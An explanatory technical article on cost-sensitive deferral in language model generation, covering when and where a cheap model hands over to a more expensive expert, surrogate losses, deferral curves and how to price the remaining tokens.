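# Cost-Sensitive Deferral in Language Model Generation

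## What a model that can defer has to decide

In cost-sensitive deferral, a cheap language model writes by default and hands over to a more capable, more expensive alternative when the likely gain in quality justifies the extra cost. The alternative may be a larger language model, an optimisation program or a person. The idea grew out of statistical work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In its newer form, the cheap model can hand over partway through an answer, even in the middle of a sentence.

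A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. So after any token, the model can defer to another source for the next token or all the rest.

A system that can defer has three parts. The predictor, h, is the cheap model. The expert, e, is whatever the predictor can defer to. The rejector, r, is the function that decides whether, or where, the predictor defers to the expert.

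A news article might report that a ferry company has cancelled its winter sailings because the harbour wall has cracked. The predictor summarizes it as "The ferry company has cancelled all winter sailings to the island because of a strike by its crew over pay." The first fourteen words are fine. The fifteenth, "strike", is false, and the next five only add detail to the false claim. A better model would have continued with "crack in the harbour wall". The rejector has to identify the point where the error begins from the article and the text so far, without a correct summary to check against.

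### The loss and the best rule

The simplest version of the problem is whole deferral, in which the expert produces the entire output or none of it. Let x be the input, y the correct output and h(x) the predictor's output. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, give the standard learning-to-defer loss, which has two branches:

- if r(x) < 0, the predictor keeps the case and the system pays l(y, h(x)), the predictor's loss;
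- if r(x) ≥ 0, the expert takes the case and the system pays c(x, y, e), the deferral cost.

The deferral cost can cover the expert's mistakes, the cost of asking, or both. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sends questions about a passage to one of several models. Its deferral cost is α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β, where α weights the expert's errors and β is the cost of the query. With α = 0, the deferral cost is always β, as if the expert were always right.

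The penalty for querying the expert, β, has to be in the same units as the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, then β = 0.15 means that one call to the expert is as bad as a 15-percentage-point rise in the chance of a wrong answer. Whoever runs the system has to choose β, because no dataset contains it.

The best rule follows in a few lines. Fix an input x. The correct output is still uncertain, so each branch has an expected value: keeping the case costs E[l(y, h(x)) | x] on average, and deferring costs E[c(x, y, e) | x]. An unrestricted rejector can choose separately for every x, and no choice at one input affects the loss at another. The total is therefore smallest when the rejector takes the cheaper branch each time:

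defer when E[l(y, h(x)) | x] > E[c(x, y, e) | x].

When the two sides are equal, either choice gives the same expected loss. If the only loss comes from being wrong, the rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the predictor's best label. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove this version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

Suppose three kinds of article are equally common, a summary is either right or wrong, α is 1, and the query price is 0.15.

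| Article | Predictor's chance of error | Expert's chance of error | Deferral cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | defer |
| B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 | keep |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | keep |

On article B, the predictor should keep the case even though the expert is more accurate, because the improvement of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.15 penalty for deferring. On article C, the predictor is close to guessing, but it should still keep the case because the expert is nearly as bad and deferring adds a penalty. The best rule gives an average loss of about 0.29, compared with 0.31 for never deferring and 0.35 for always deferring.

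In this example, any threshold on the predictor's own error that sends article A to the expert must also send article C, where the predictor is even less reliable. The average loss is then about 0.33, so the best threshold is one that never defers. Deferring on A but not C requires information about the expert, which the predictor's confidence does not contain.

### From rejecting to deferring

The early work had no expert to defer to. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged one. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and minimised the expected total. He also considered minimising errors for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970) worked out the general relation between the error and rejection rates. With a fixed penalty c for a rejection and a penalty of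 1 for an error, the best rule is to reject when the chance of error is at least c. In a two-class problem, c must be below one half for rejection to be useful, because guessing at random has an expected penalty of one half.

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) makes the rejector a separate function, learned together with the predictor, because the scores of a predictor from a limited family can be misleading. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the best linear predictor switches class at a point θ, but the inputs worth rejecting are all those on one side of a different point. A threshold on the predictor's score can only reject a band centred on θ, so it cannot reject exactly those inputs.

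The penalty for rejection was still a constant. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced it with the loss of the person or system that receives the case, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older problem of learning when to reject is the special case in which this second decision-maker has the same loss on every example. Their medical example parallels article C: a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, but the doctor is worse, so the model should make the call despite its uncertainty. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong credit Mozannar and Sontag with later developing the first training loss for this problem with a proof that it leads to the best rule.

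### Why training needs a substitute loss

The best rule depends on expected losses that nobody knows, so the rejector has to learn from examples. Gradient-based training cannot minimize the learning-to-defer loss directly, because the loss depends on r(x) only through its sign. Changing r(x) from −2 to −1 leaves the loss unchanged, while changing it from −0.01 to 0.01 makes the loss jump from one branch to the other. The slope that training would follow is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Searching over the possible patterns of decisions is not an efficient alternative. Montreuil and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

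The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that training can minimise in place of the true one. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs for classification by treating "defer" as one more label. A network scores each real label and "defer", then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The surrogate is the negative logarithm of the correct label's share. On training examples that the expert got right, it adds the negative logarithm of the share for "defer". The loss therefore depends only on the correct label's share when the expert was wrong. When the expert was right, raising either share lowers that share's term in the loss, but leaves less for the other.

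If the expert is right on an input with probability p, minimizing this surrogate gives each label a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + p, and gives "defer" a share of p/(1 + p). All the shares have the same divisor, so picking the largest one reproduces the best rule. For example, if the most likely label has probability 0.70 and the expert is right with probability 0.90, their shares are about 0.37 and 0.47, so the system defers. A more general form of the surrogate handles query prices by weighting each option according to how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one.

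Consistency is the name for this property: with unlimited data and an unrestricted rejector, minimising the surrogate also minimises the true loss. Not every plausible surrogate has it. The usual proof goes through an inequality between two gaps. Let R(f) be the expected true loss of a system f and R_min the lowest value that any system can reach, and let S(f) and S_min be the same quantities for the surrogate. The surrogate is consistent if

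R(f) − R_min ≤ Γ(S(f) − S_min)

for some function Γ that never decreases, is continuous at zero and has Γ(0) = 0. Each difference is an excess risk, the distance from the best achievable result. As training drives the surrogate's excess to zero, the inequality drags the true excess down with it.

How useful this guarantee is in practice depends on Γ. For one of the surrogates of Cortes and colleagues, Γ multiplies the surrogate excess by 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)), where c is the rejection cost. At c = 0.25 the factor is about 2.7, so a surrogate excess of 0.03 caps the true excess at 0.08. At c = 0.45 the factor is about 18. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) proves another linear bound, for routers that choose among T classifiers on a question with K possible answers. Its factor is T(K − 1), or 6 for two classifiers and four answers.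 The bound for the logistic surrogate that Mao and colleagues analyse contains a square root, which makes it much weaker near zero. With one expert, a surrogate excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the true excess is below about 0.28. These are all worst-case bounds, and a trained system may do far better.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee an optimal rejector in practice, because a real rejector is a particular network trained on a finite sample. Montreuil and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail once the choice of functions is restricted, for instance to linear ones. Mao and colleagues prove bounds for specific families of functions to fill that gap. If the query price β used in training is wrong, the rejector converges on the best rule for that β rather than for the correct one.

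Training can fit the predictor and the rejector together, or fit only the rejector to an existing predictor. Mozannar and Sontag describe a dataset with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the predictor is limited to a linear boundary. A predictor trained alone has to fit both groups and fails to separate the classes in either. If it is trained with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Rayan and Tewari forgo this gain by fitting only the rejector to an already trained predictor, which is much more practical when the predictor is a language model. The best deferral rule is then the one that works best for that predictor, whatever its weaknesses.

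### Why a whole text is the wrong unit

A classifier produces one label, so the predictor and the expert can't split the work, but a summary has many tokens, and the expert's cost usually grows with the number it has to produce. With whole deferral on the ferry article, the expert writes a complete new sentence to repair the last few words. If its version is "The ferry company has cancelled all winter sailings to the island because of a crack in the harbour wall", it has written nineteen words, although the predictor had already got the first fourteen right. If the predictor had handed over at the fifteenth word, the expert would have written only five. Rayan and Tewari make the same point with part-of-speech tagging, where an expert could tag only the few uncertain sentences in a paragraph. They add that the predictor's finished portion can give the expert context and lower the cost of completing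 the rest.

Waiting for an error to become obvious also causes problems, because each token depends on the ones before it and a mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. After "a strike", "by its crew" is a sensible continuation, and the predictor may be confident about it. An expert that takes over at "crew" has to continue a sentence about an industrial dispute. If the expert had supplied only the word "crack" instead of "strike", the predictor might have finished the sentence correctly by itself. Some errors, such as a wrong digit in a price, do stay local, but a rejector cannot rely on that.

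When generating text, a system has to decide where to defer as well as whether to. It can hand over once, with the expert writing everything after that point, or choose between the predictor and the expert at every token.

### Measuring the trade-off

Any rejector can lower the system's errors by deferring more, provided that the expert is better than the predictor, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to compare two rejectors. Rayan and Tewari use a deferral curve, which plots the system's loss against the number of tokens deferred. Each threshold on the rejector's score gives one point on the curve. The predictor writes every token at the left end, and the expert writes every token at the right end. A good rejector's curve falls steeply at first, because the first tokens it defers are the ones where the expert helps most. The area under the deferral curve (AUDC) summarizes the plot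 in one number, and lower is better.

The baseline is a random rejector, which decides whether to defer by flipping a biased coin. Plotting its expected loss against the number of deferred tokens gives a straight line from the predictor's loss to the expert's. Suppose that outputs have 20 tokens, the predictor alone has a loss of 0.75 and the expert alone has a loss of 0.65. The area under the random rejector's line is 14. If another rejector reduces the loss to 0.67 after deferring only five tokens, and its curve is straight before and after that point, the area is 13.45.

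That is an improvement of only about 4 percent, but if the expert's 0.65 is the lowest possible loss, even a perfect rejector has an area of 13, so this one has captured a little over half of the available improvement. The lowest possible loss also affects the percentages in Rayan and Tewari's experiments. On news summaries, their optimal reference rejector improves on the random one by only 15.48 percent. On the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it improves by 100 percent, because they measure loss there as the extra distance over the expert's own tour and the lowest possible loss is zero. The percentages from the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

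AUDC also doesn't account for query price. The horizontal axis counts deferred tokens as if each cost the same, and the area weights every deferral budget equally, including those an operator would never choose.

Building a working system starts with the expert, because what it can accept from the predictor limits where a handover can happen. The next step is to assign a cost to the remaining tokens. Deferring based on the predictor's own confidence requires no training, so it serves as the baseline that a trained rejector has to beat, whether that rejector picks one handover point or decides at every token. A per-token rejector also has to account for how each deferral affects later tokens. The last steps are to set the threshold and test whether the system saves anything.

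## Choosing how much of the output can be handed over

An expert must be able to work with what the predictor passes to it. A language model can usually continue a half-written answer by a single token. Other experts can finish a partial answer but cannot efficiently add just one piece of it, and some can only start from the original question. For the ferry summary, these experts would have to supply one word, five words or nineteen, respectively. If the expert then hands control back, the predictor must also be able to continue from text it did not write.

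| Amount handed over | What the expert must be able to do | When control returns | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output, before the predictor writes | Answer the original input | Never | One decision, and no draft to pay for | The decision rests on the input alone |
| Whole output, after a draft | Answer the original input | Never | The system can check the draft | Each deferral costs a draft plus a full expert answer |
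| Everything after one point | Complete a partial output | Never | Keeps a good opening, with one switch | The expert inherits earlier mistakes and rewrites good later tokens |
| A span or reasoning step | Continue a partial output and stop at a boundary | At the end of the span | Local help with few switches | The boundaries may not match the difficult parts |
| A single token | Supply the next token of any partial output | After that token | One token can prevent a chain of errors | A decision at every token and frequent switching |

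An expert that can supply the next token can also finish a partial answer by supplying one token after another, and an expert that can finish a partial answer can write a whole one by starting from an empty one. The expert's abilities therefore determine the smallest piece that can be handed over, and larger pieces remain possible. Rayan and Tewari use this to build a whole-deferral baseline by restricting their one-time rejector to two handover points, 1 (the expert writes everything) and L+1 (the expert writes nothing).

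### Handing over the whole task

To defer before the small model writes anything, a system has to predict from the prompt whether that model will succeed. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gets this prediction from the small model itself, Qwen3-8B. A language model processes the whole prompt before it starts writing and stores the intermediate results. IntroLM adds special tokens to the end of the prompt, and a small classifier converts the model's internal state at those tokens into an estimated probability of a correct answer. IntroLM also adds weights to the model, but these affect only the special tokens, which the system discards before writing starts, so its answers are the same as the unmodified model's. If the estimate reaches a threshold, Qwen3-8B writes the answer from its stored results. Otherwise, Qwen3-32B processes the prompt from the beginning and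 writes the whole answer.

Given two random questions from a mixture of general knowledge and maths, one that Qwen3-8B answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, IntroLM scores the first higher 89.1 percent of the time. DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate text classifier, does so 75.8 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with long reference passages, the figures are 86.3 and 71.8 percent. Most of IntroLM's advantage comes from using Qwen3-8B's own internal state, with or without special tokens. A plain classifier on that state at the last token of the prompt reaches 87.1 percent on the first set and 81.0 percent on HotpotQA.

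Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues report that, at equal reliability, IntroLM calls the large model 30 percent less often on average than a conventional router on the first set, and 41 percent less often on HotpotQA. Their measure of reliability treats Qwen3-32B as always right, so, unlike in article C, a question that both models would get wrong counts as a good one to defer.

A system that waits for a draft before deciding whether to defer has more information for that decision. FrugalGPT, for example, runs models in sequence until one produces a good enough answer. However, the total cost of a deferred query includes all the earlier drafts.

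*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement for coding agents, which edit a software project, run its tests and try again over many steps. GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, attempts each task first. GLM-4.7, with 355 billion, takes over if the small model runs out of time, produces no patch or fails the tests. The time limit can interrupt the small model partway, but this is still whole deferral because the large model starts again from the original task, without the small model's edits or notes. Restarting wastes the small model's work but also removes any mistakes that might have misled the large one.

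If a small-model attempt costs on average a fraction s of a large-model run, and the small model completes a share q of the tasks, then starting with the small model costs about s + (1 − q) of a large-model run per task. This saves money only if q is greater than s. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 62 percent of the easy tasks, 36 percent of the medium ones and 2 percent of the hard ones, so almost every first attempt on a hard task is an added expense.

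Zhou and colleagues calculated the combined system's results from separate recordings of the two models on 466 tasks, without running the system itself. With a limit of 120 minutes for the small model, the total fell 16.4 percent, from 2,585 to 2,160 GPU-hours, and the share of solved tasks rose from 71.2 to 73.4 percent. The average time per task doubled, from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes, which may be acceptable for background work but not for someone waiting at a screen.

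The simulation accepts a small-model patch only if it passes all of the benchmark's own tests, so adding the small model could not have reduced the number of solved tasks. An agent working on a new issue rarely has such complete tests. The experiment is also only weak evidence that elapsed time is a good signal for deferral. The saving was largest when the small model's time limit was 120 minutes, which was already the limit for every run. At that setting, the small model's limit has no added effect, and deferral depends mostly on the tests.

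### Two tasks with different experts

Rayan and Tewari test partial deferral on two tasks, whose experts have different abilities. In the travelling salesman task, the output is a tour of 50 cities, and each city counts as one token. The predictor is PointerNet, a neural network that builds the tour one city at a time, and the expert is Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Rayan and Tewari draw the cities' coordinates from a normal distribution. They measure how much longer each tour is than Gurobi's, in percent. The random rejector's AUDC is 306 over 50 cities, which implies that PointerNet's unaided tours are about 12 percent longer than Gurobi's.

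Gurobi can keep the first part of PointerNet's tour fixed and search for the best way to finish it. If PointerNet has already placed 40 of 50 cities, there are about 3.6 million ways to order the remaining 10, compared with about 3 × 10⁶² possible tours of all 50. A solver does not try every order, but the smaller problem is still much easier.

However, asking Gurobi for only the next city is impractical, because it has to work out the rest of the tour to choose that city. Supplying one city takes about as much computation as supplying all the remaining ones. Ten separate requests would mean solving ten versions of the problem and discarding most of each solution. One-time deferral is therefore the finest practical division of the output for this expert, though the solver can't undo a bad choice in the part of the tour built before it takes over.

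The other task is to summarize news articles from XSUM, a dataset of articles with very short reference summaries. The predictor is t5-small and the expert is t5-base, a larger model from the same family. Rayan and Tewari fine-tune both on XSUM and limit every summary to 20 tokens. The loss is 1 minus ROUGE-1, a score for how many words a summary shares with the reference. This is a crude measure of quality, because writing "strike" instead of "crack" in the ferry summary would raise the loss about as much as any other wrong word, although it makes the summary false.

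T5-base can write a whole summary, finish one that t5-small has started, or supply one token and return control. Because the two models share a vocabulary, we can compare all three sizes of handover on summarization with the same pair of models. The table gives the best result for each size, as the percentage reduction in AUDC relative to the random rejector, averaged over five runs of 100 test examples.

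| Amount handed over | Travelling salesman | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 6.23 | 0.35 |
| Everything after one point | 11.52 | 2.35 |
| Single tokens | not suitable | 7.63 |
| Optimal reference | 100 | 15.48 |

The reference has the lowest possible loss even when it defers nothing, so no real rejector could match it. On the summaries, token-level deferral achieves about half of the reference's improvement, one-time deferral about 15 percent and whole-output deferral almost nothing. Even an untrained token-level rule, based on the predictor's confidence, reaches 5.48 percent, which is better than every one-time or whole-output method. For this pair of models, the size of the deferral mattered more than training the rejector.

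The advantage of one-time over whole deferral is less certain on the summaries. Rayan and Tewari report a standard deviation of 4.03 points for the one-time rejector's improvement in their main results, but 0.80 in their appendix for what appears to be the same rejector. The travelling salesman result is clearer, since the improvement nearly doubles and the standard deviations are a little over 2 points.

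AUDC leaves out the time needed to run the rejector and switch between models. That omission favours token-level deferral, which needs the most decisions.

### Switching at sentences and stages

A system can hand over a sentence or a stage of the answer, as a middle option between a single handover and a choice at every token. Rayan and Tewari leave such spans to future work. *RelayGen* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) tries them with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before the final answer. In this system, the large model writes by default and the small model takes over the easier parts.

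RelayGen uses particular words as signals that an easy stretch is about to begin. To choose them, Song and colleagues generated 160 worked solutions to 40 competition maths problems with the large model, then ran the small model over the text. At each token they measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. A wide gap means that the model gives one token a much higher probability than any other. A word such as "therefore" or "now" became a switch cue if the average gap over the rest of its sentence exceeded the overall average by at least one standard error.

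When the large model writes a cue, the small model finishes the sentence and the large model resumes, which can happen many times in one solution. Once the working is complete, the small model writes the whole final answer. Both models store their earlier calculations, so after a switch the model taking over only has to process the text added since its last turn.

With Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-1.7B, switching at every candidate cue word instead of only the selected ones reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, from 68.33 to 60.00 percent. Intuition isn't a reliable way to choose the words, because the text after "thus" tended to be easy, while the text after "so" was not consistently easy.

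In a separate test of the final stage, Qwen3-32B wrote the working for 728 maths and science problems, and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth of its size, wrote the final answers. In 727 cases the result matched the answer that Qwen3-32B gave by itself. This is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim, because the finished working normally already contains the solution and the small model only has to restate it. The test also compared only final results, not the quality of the explanations. Handing over the final answer still makes a worthwhile saving per token, because a model has to take the entire working into account for every token it writes at that stage.

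The complete system lost little accuracy with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-1.7B. On AIME 2025 it scored 68.33 percent, against 70.00 for the large model and 31.67 for the small one. The gap to the large model is two answers out of 120, from four attempts at each of 30 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 64.58 to 63.64. With an older pair of models, it fell more on the same questions, from 60.61 to 56.82.

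Speed is one reason to avoid single-token switching, even when the expert allows it. RelayGen was 1.29 times as fast as the large model alone, with the large model writing about 70 percent of the tokens. R2R, a router that chooses between the models at every token, cut the large model's share to 19 percent but was only 1.30 times as fast. If the small model's tokens took no time and the answers stayed the same length, a 19 percent share would make the system about five times as fast. Song and colleagues attribute the shortfall to running the router before every token and constantly switching models.

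Longer spans also work better with speculative decoding, in which a faster component drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Frequent switches cut the drafts short. One such method made the large model 1.79 times as fast, and combining it with RelayGen raised the figure to 2.20. All of these speeds come from five problems with five runs each, so small differences between them mean little.

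### Letting the large model start

In RelayGen, the large model completes its reasoning before the small one writes the final answer. *Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the handover much earlier. The large model writes short notes on the goal, the plan, the relevant facts and the first steps of the solution. These notes go into the small model's prompt as guidance, so it doesn't have to continue the large model's text. The small model then does most of the reasoning and writes the answer, and the large model doesn't take over again.

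The notes can be about 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens long. After each stage, the small model processes the question and the notes so far, and a classifier uses that model's uncertainty to estimate whether it can now answer correctly. If so, the large model stops. If the notes never seem sufficient, the system uses the stage with the highest score, which may be the one with no notes. The classifier's training labels record only whether the small model answered correctly. The mechanism, which Fu and colleagues call cost-aware, accounts for cost by trying the shorter notes first.

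On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model guided by notes from a 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.46 percent. The small model alone scored 77.14 and the large model alone 80.90, and the combination used 59 percent of the large model's computation. Most of the gain came from the notes. Always writing 1,000 tokens of them gave 83.18 percent, so deciding when to stop added only 0.28 points. It also saved about 5 percent of the computation.

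Tandem's lead over the large model may also depend on the set-up. Fu and colleagues limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the large model's score. Song and colleagues measured 93.50 percent for the same model on MATH500, a subset of the MATH test problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and different sampling settings. On a test of 164 programming problems, Tandem scored 85.37 percent, below the large model's 89.02 but far above the small model's 65.24.

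More help from the large model sometimes made the small model fail. In 460 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, the large model stopped too early for the small one to succeed. In another 310, it stopped too late, and the small model failed with longer notes but would have succeeded with shorter ones or none. Choosing the right stage every time would give an accuracy of 98.86 percent, but that figure is optimistic because it assumes choosing among four attempts after seeing which are correct.

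In this arrangement, the large model only has to respond to a prompt, so it can be a commercial model that gives no access to its internal calculations. With notes from GPT-4o-mini, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.29 percent on counting and probability problems, compared with about 74 percent on its own and 75 percent for GPT-4o-mini alone. The combination cost $0.77 per thousand problems, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini by itself.

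The small model has to be good enough to use the guidance. On the same type of problem, notes from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 75.95 to 82.49 percent, slightly above the large model's own 82.07. With the same amount of help, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 59.92 to only 67.09 percent. A 14-billion-parameter model had little left to gain, and its score rose from 79.96 to 80.38 percent.

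## Putting a price on the tokens that remain

A system that can hand over part of an answer to an expert needs a price for each part. A rejector can learn to estimate the expert's likely error from examples, but the query price has to come from what the expert charges or how long it takes. Both depend on how much text the expert has to process and write.

### Errors and money on one scale

To add the expert's error to the query price, the operator has to decide how much money a reduction in loss is worth. Suppose the articles are 500 tokens long and the expert costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the rates that *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists for GPT-6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. A complete 20-token summary then costs $0.0012. If the operator would pay $0.60 per thousand summaries to lower the average loss by 0.10, one unit of loss is worth $0.006 per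 summary. Dividing $0.0012 by $0.006 gives a query price of 0.20. A newspaper that publishes the summaries unchecked might value accuracy ten times as highly, which would make its query price for the same expert 0.02.

An experiment in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) varies the fee for consulting an expert while keeping the experts and the data fixed. For each forecast from the Jena weather data, the system can use its own forecast for free or consult an outside expert for a fee. It consulted an expert every time when there was no fee, 75.3 percent of the time at a fee of 0.4, 39.9 percent at 1.6, 13.7 percent at 3.2 and never at 6.4.

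At the highest fee, always deferring had a cost of 8.898 and never deferring had a cost of 4.183. Subtracting the fee leaves about 2.5 for the experts' errors, so the experts improved on the predictor's forecasts by about 1.7 on average. At a fee of 3.2, nearly twice that improvement, the system still deferred in some cases because it expected a much larger benefit from them. The average improvement is therefore not enough to decide which individual cases are worth the fee.

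### One token or everything after it

In token-level deferral, the cost at position j covers a single expert token. Rayan and Tewari allow this cost to be either a constant query price or the expert's error on that token. Their news-summary experiment uses only the error, which is 1 if the token appears nowhere in the reference summary and 0 if it does, whichever model supplied the token. The query price is therefore zero during training, and the operator controls spending afterwards by setting the threshold.

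In one-time deferral, the price at j has to cover everything from j to the end. Rayan and Tewari add a query price a_j to the loss of the finished output, using the schedule

a_j = a_1 (L − j + 1)/L.

Here L is the length of the output, L − j + 1 is the number of tokens left for the expert, and a_1 is the cost of having the expert write the whole output. Each remaining token costs a_1/L, so never deferring (j = L+1) costs nothing.

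The two kinds of price can add the same amount to the loss. The token-level loss is an average over all L positions, so in a 20-token summary, a constant price of 0.20 per deferred token adds 0.01 for each deferred token, or 0.15 for fifteen. With a_1 = 0.20, handing over the last fifteen tokens at once also adds 0.15. Matching the prices this way assumes that fifteen separate requests cost the same as one request for fifteen tokens, which is rarely true.

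The table shows an invented example with L = 20, a_1 = 0.20 and five possible handover points. The output loss is the loss of the finished summary, which combines the predictor's tokens before the handover with the expert's tokens after it.

| Handover point | Expert's tokens | Output loss | Query price | Total | Total if a_1 = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
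| 6 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | **0.75** | 0.90 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 21 (never) | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | **0.78** |

Point 6 has the lowest total. The predictor's first five tokens don't increase the loss, so the system gets the same loss as a complete expert summary for three-quarters of the price. Waiting until point 11 lowers the price by another 0.05 but adds 0.06 to the loss. If a_1 doubles, the best choice is never to defer.

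At a_1 = 0.24, the totals for points 6, 11 and 21 are all 0.78, and at any higher value never deferring is best. Raising a_1 by just over a fifth therefore moves the best decision from fifteen expert tokens to none, without passing through ten or five. Since training turns totals like these into weights on the handover points, a modest error in a_1 can train the rejector to make the wrong decision for a whole group of articles.

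### Choosing the price of a whole answer

Rayan and Tewari trained one-time rejectors with several values of a_1 and compared their deferral curves. Extreme values often gave a worse trade-off between loss and deferred tokens. The best price per token was 0.01 for the travelling salesman problem and either 0.01 or 0.015 for the summaries, so a_1 was 0.50 for a 50-city tour and 0.20 or 0.30 for a 20-token summary. The per-token prices are in different units, distance on the map for the tours and a share of the ROUGE-1 score for the summaries.

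Extreme prices probably work badly because they make the training examples too similar. The best choice for nearly every article is to hand over at the start if the expert's price is close to zero, and never to hand over if it is very high. In both cases the rejector has few examples from which to learn when the handover point matters.

As a rule of thumb, Rayan and Tewari suggest setting a_1 to the median difference in accuracy between the expert and the predictor on the training data. The accuracy gained from a whole expert answer then exceeds a_1 for about half of the training examples, so neither the expert nor the predictor is always the better choice.

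This rule doesn't account for what the expert charges. If the provider raised its rates tenfold, the median difference in accuracy would stay the same, and so would a_1. AUDC doesn't include the expert's charges either, so the best values in the sensitivity test are training settings and indicate little about real costs. An operator can still limit spending through the threshold, but in Rayan and Tewari's one-time method the threshold only controls whether the system defers, and the training price has already influenced where it does so.

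The rule also fits poorly with the higher of the two best summary prices. The random rejector's AUDC of about 1,434 over 20 tokens implies that the losses of t5-small and t5-base average about 0.72. The optimal reference's AUDC of 1,212 implies a lowest possible loss of about 0.61. Even if t5-base reached that minimum, t5-small's loss would be about 0.83, and the average gap would be 0.22. The median gap may differ from the average, but a median of 0.30 would be surprising.

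### What part of an answer really costs

Under the linear schedule, the last five tokens of a 20-token summary cost a quarter as much as the whole summary. A provider's bill falls much more slowly as fewer tokens remain, because the expert must process the article and the predictor's text before it can write anything.

For all three commercial models whose rates *PCF All The Way Down* lists, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Take the price of one input token as the unit, and suppose the prompt has P tokens and the expert has to write the last n of the L output tokens. The input is then P + L − n tokens and the output costs 5n, so the bill is

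P + L + 4n.

This is still a straight line, but it includes a fixed term, P + L, that the linear schedule leaves out. With a 500-token article, a complete summary costs 600 units and the last five tokens cost 540. The next table applies these prices to the same example, scaled so that a complete summary still costs 0.20.

| Handover point | Linear price | Price with input included | Output loss | New total |
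|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.193 | 0.60 | 0.793 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.187 | 0.66 | 0.847 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.74 | 0.920 |
| 21 (never) | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | **0.780** |

Never deferring is now the best choice, although a_1 is the same as before. Late handovers lose the most. Point 16, which was close to the best under the linear schedule, is now the worst by a wide margin, because handing over there incurs nine-tenths of the full price for five tokens.

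The fixed part matters less for long answers. If the same prompt called for 5,000 tokens, the last quarter would cost about 41 percent of the whole. The price depends even less on the handover point at the rates *LongHarness Bench* (2026) lists for GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K2.6, because an output token costs only about 2.5 times as much as an input token. *LongHarness Bench* also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's input price doubles and its output price rises by half when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens.

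A solver's cost probably departs from the linear schedule in the other direction. Gurobi's work shrinks much faster than the number of unplaced cities, so a late handover may cost even less than an amount proportional to the remaining tokens.

The total price should also include the predictor's discarded tokens. Rayan and Tewari's one-time rejector uses the predictor's internal states and scores for the output, so t5-small apparently has to write a full draft before the rejector can choose a handover point. A handover at point 6 would then discard fifteen of the draft's tokens. The system writes this draft in every case, so the draft doesn't affect which handover point is best, but it does reduce the saving compared with using the expert for everything.

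Rayan and Tewari's loss allows any price at each handover point, so this pricing doesn't require a new loss function. An operator can set a fixed charge plus a charge per token, and charge nothing if the model never defers.

### When the expert has already processed the text

A provider can store a model's intermediate results for a piece of text and charge less when the same text is sent again. Cached input for GPT-6 Sol costs a tenth of the normal input price. The discount doesn't help much with a first handover. *TurnCost* (2026) explains in its analysis of coding agents that a newly chosen model cannot use another model's stored results, so it has to process the whole context from the beginning.

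Caching matters more for token-level deferral, where the system calls the expert repeatedly. Suppose the expert supplies the 4th, 8th, 12th, 16th and 20th tokens of the summary in five separate requests. Without caching, these requests cost about 2,580 units, more than four times the 600 units for a complete twenty-token expert summary. With caching, they cost about 750 units, before any charge for storing the text. This is still more than the complete summary costs, although a deferral curve would count the five tokens as a quarter of that cost.

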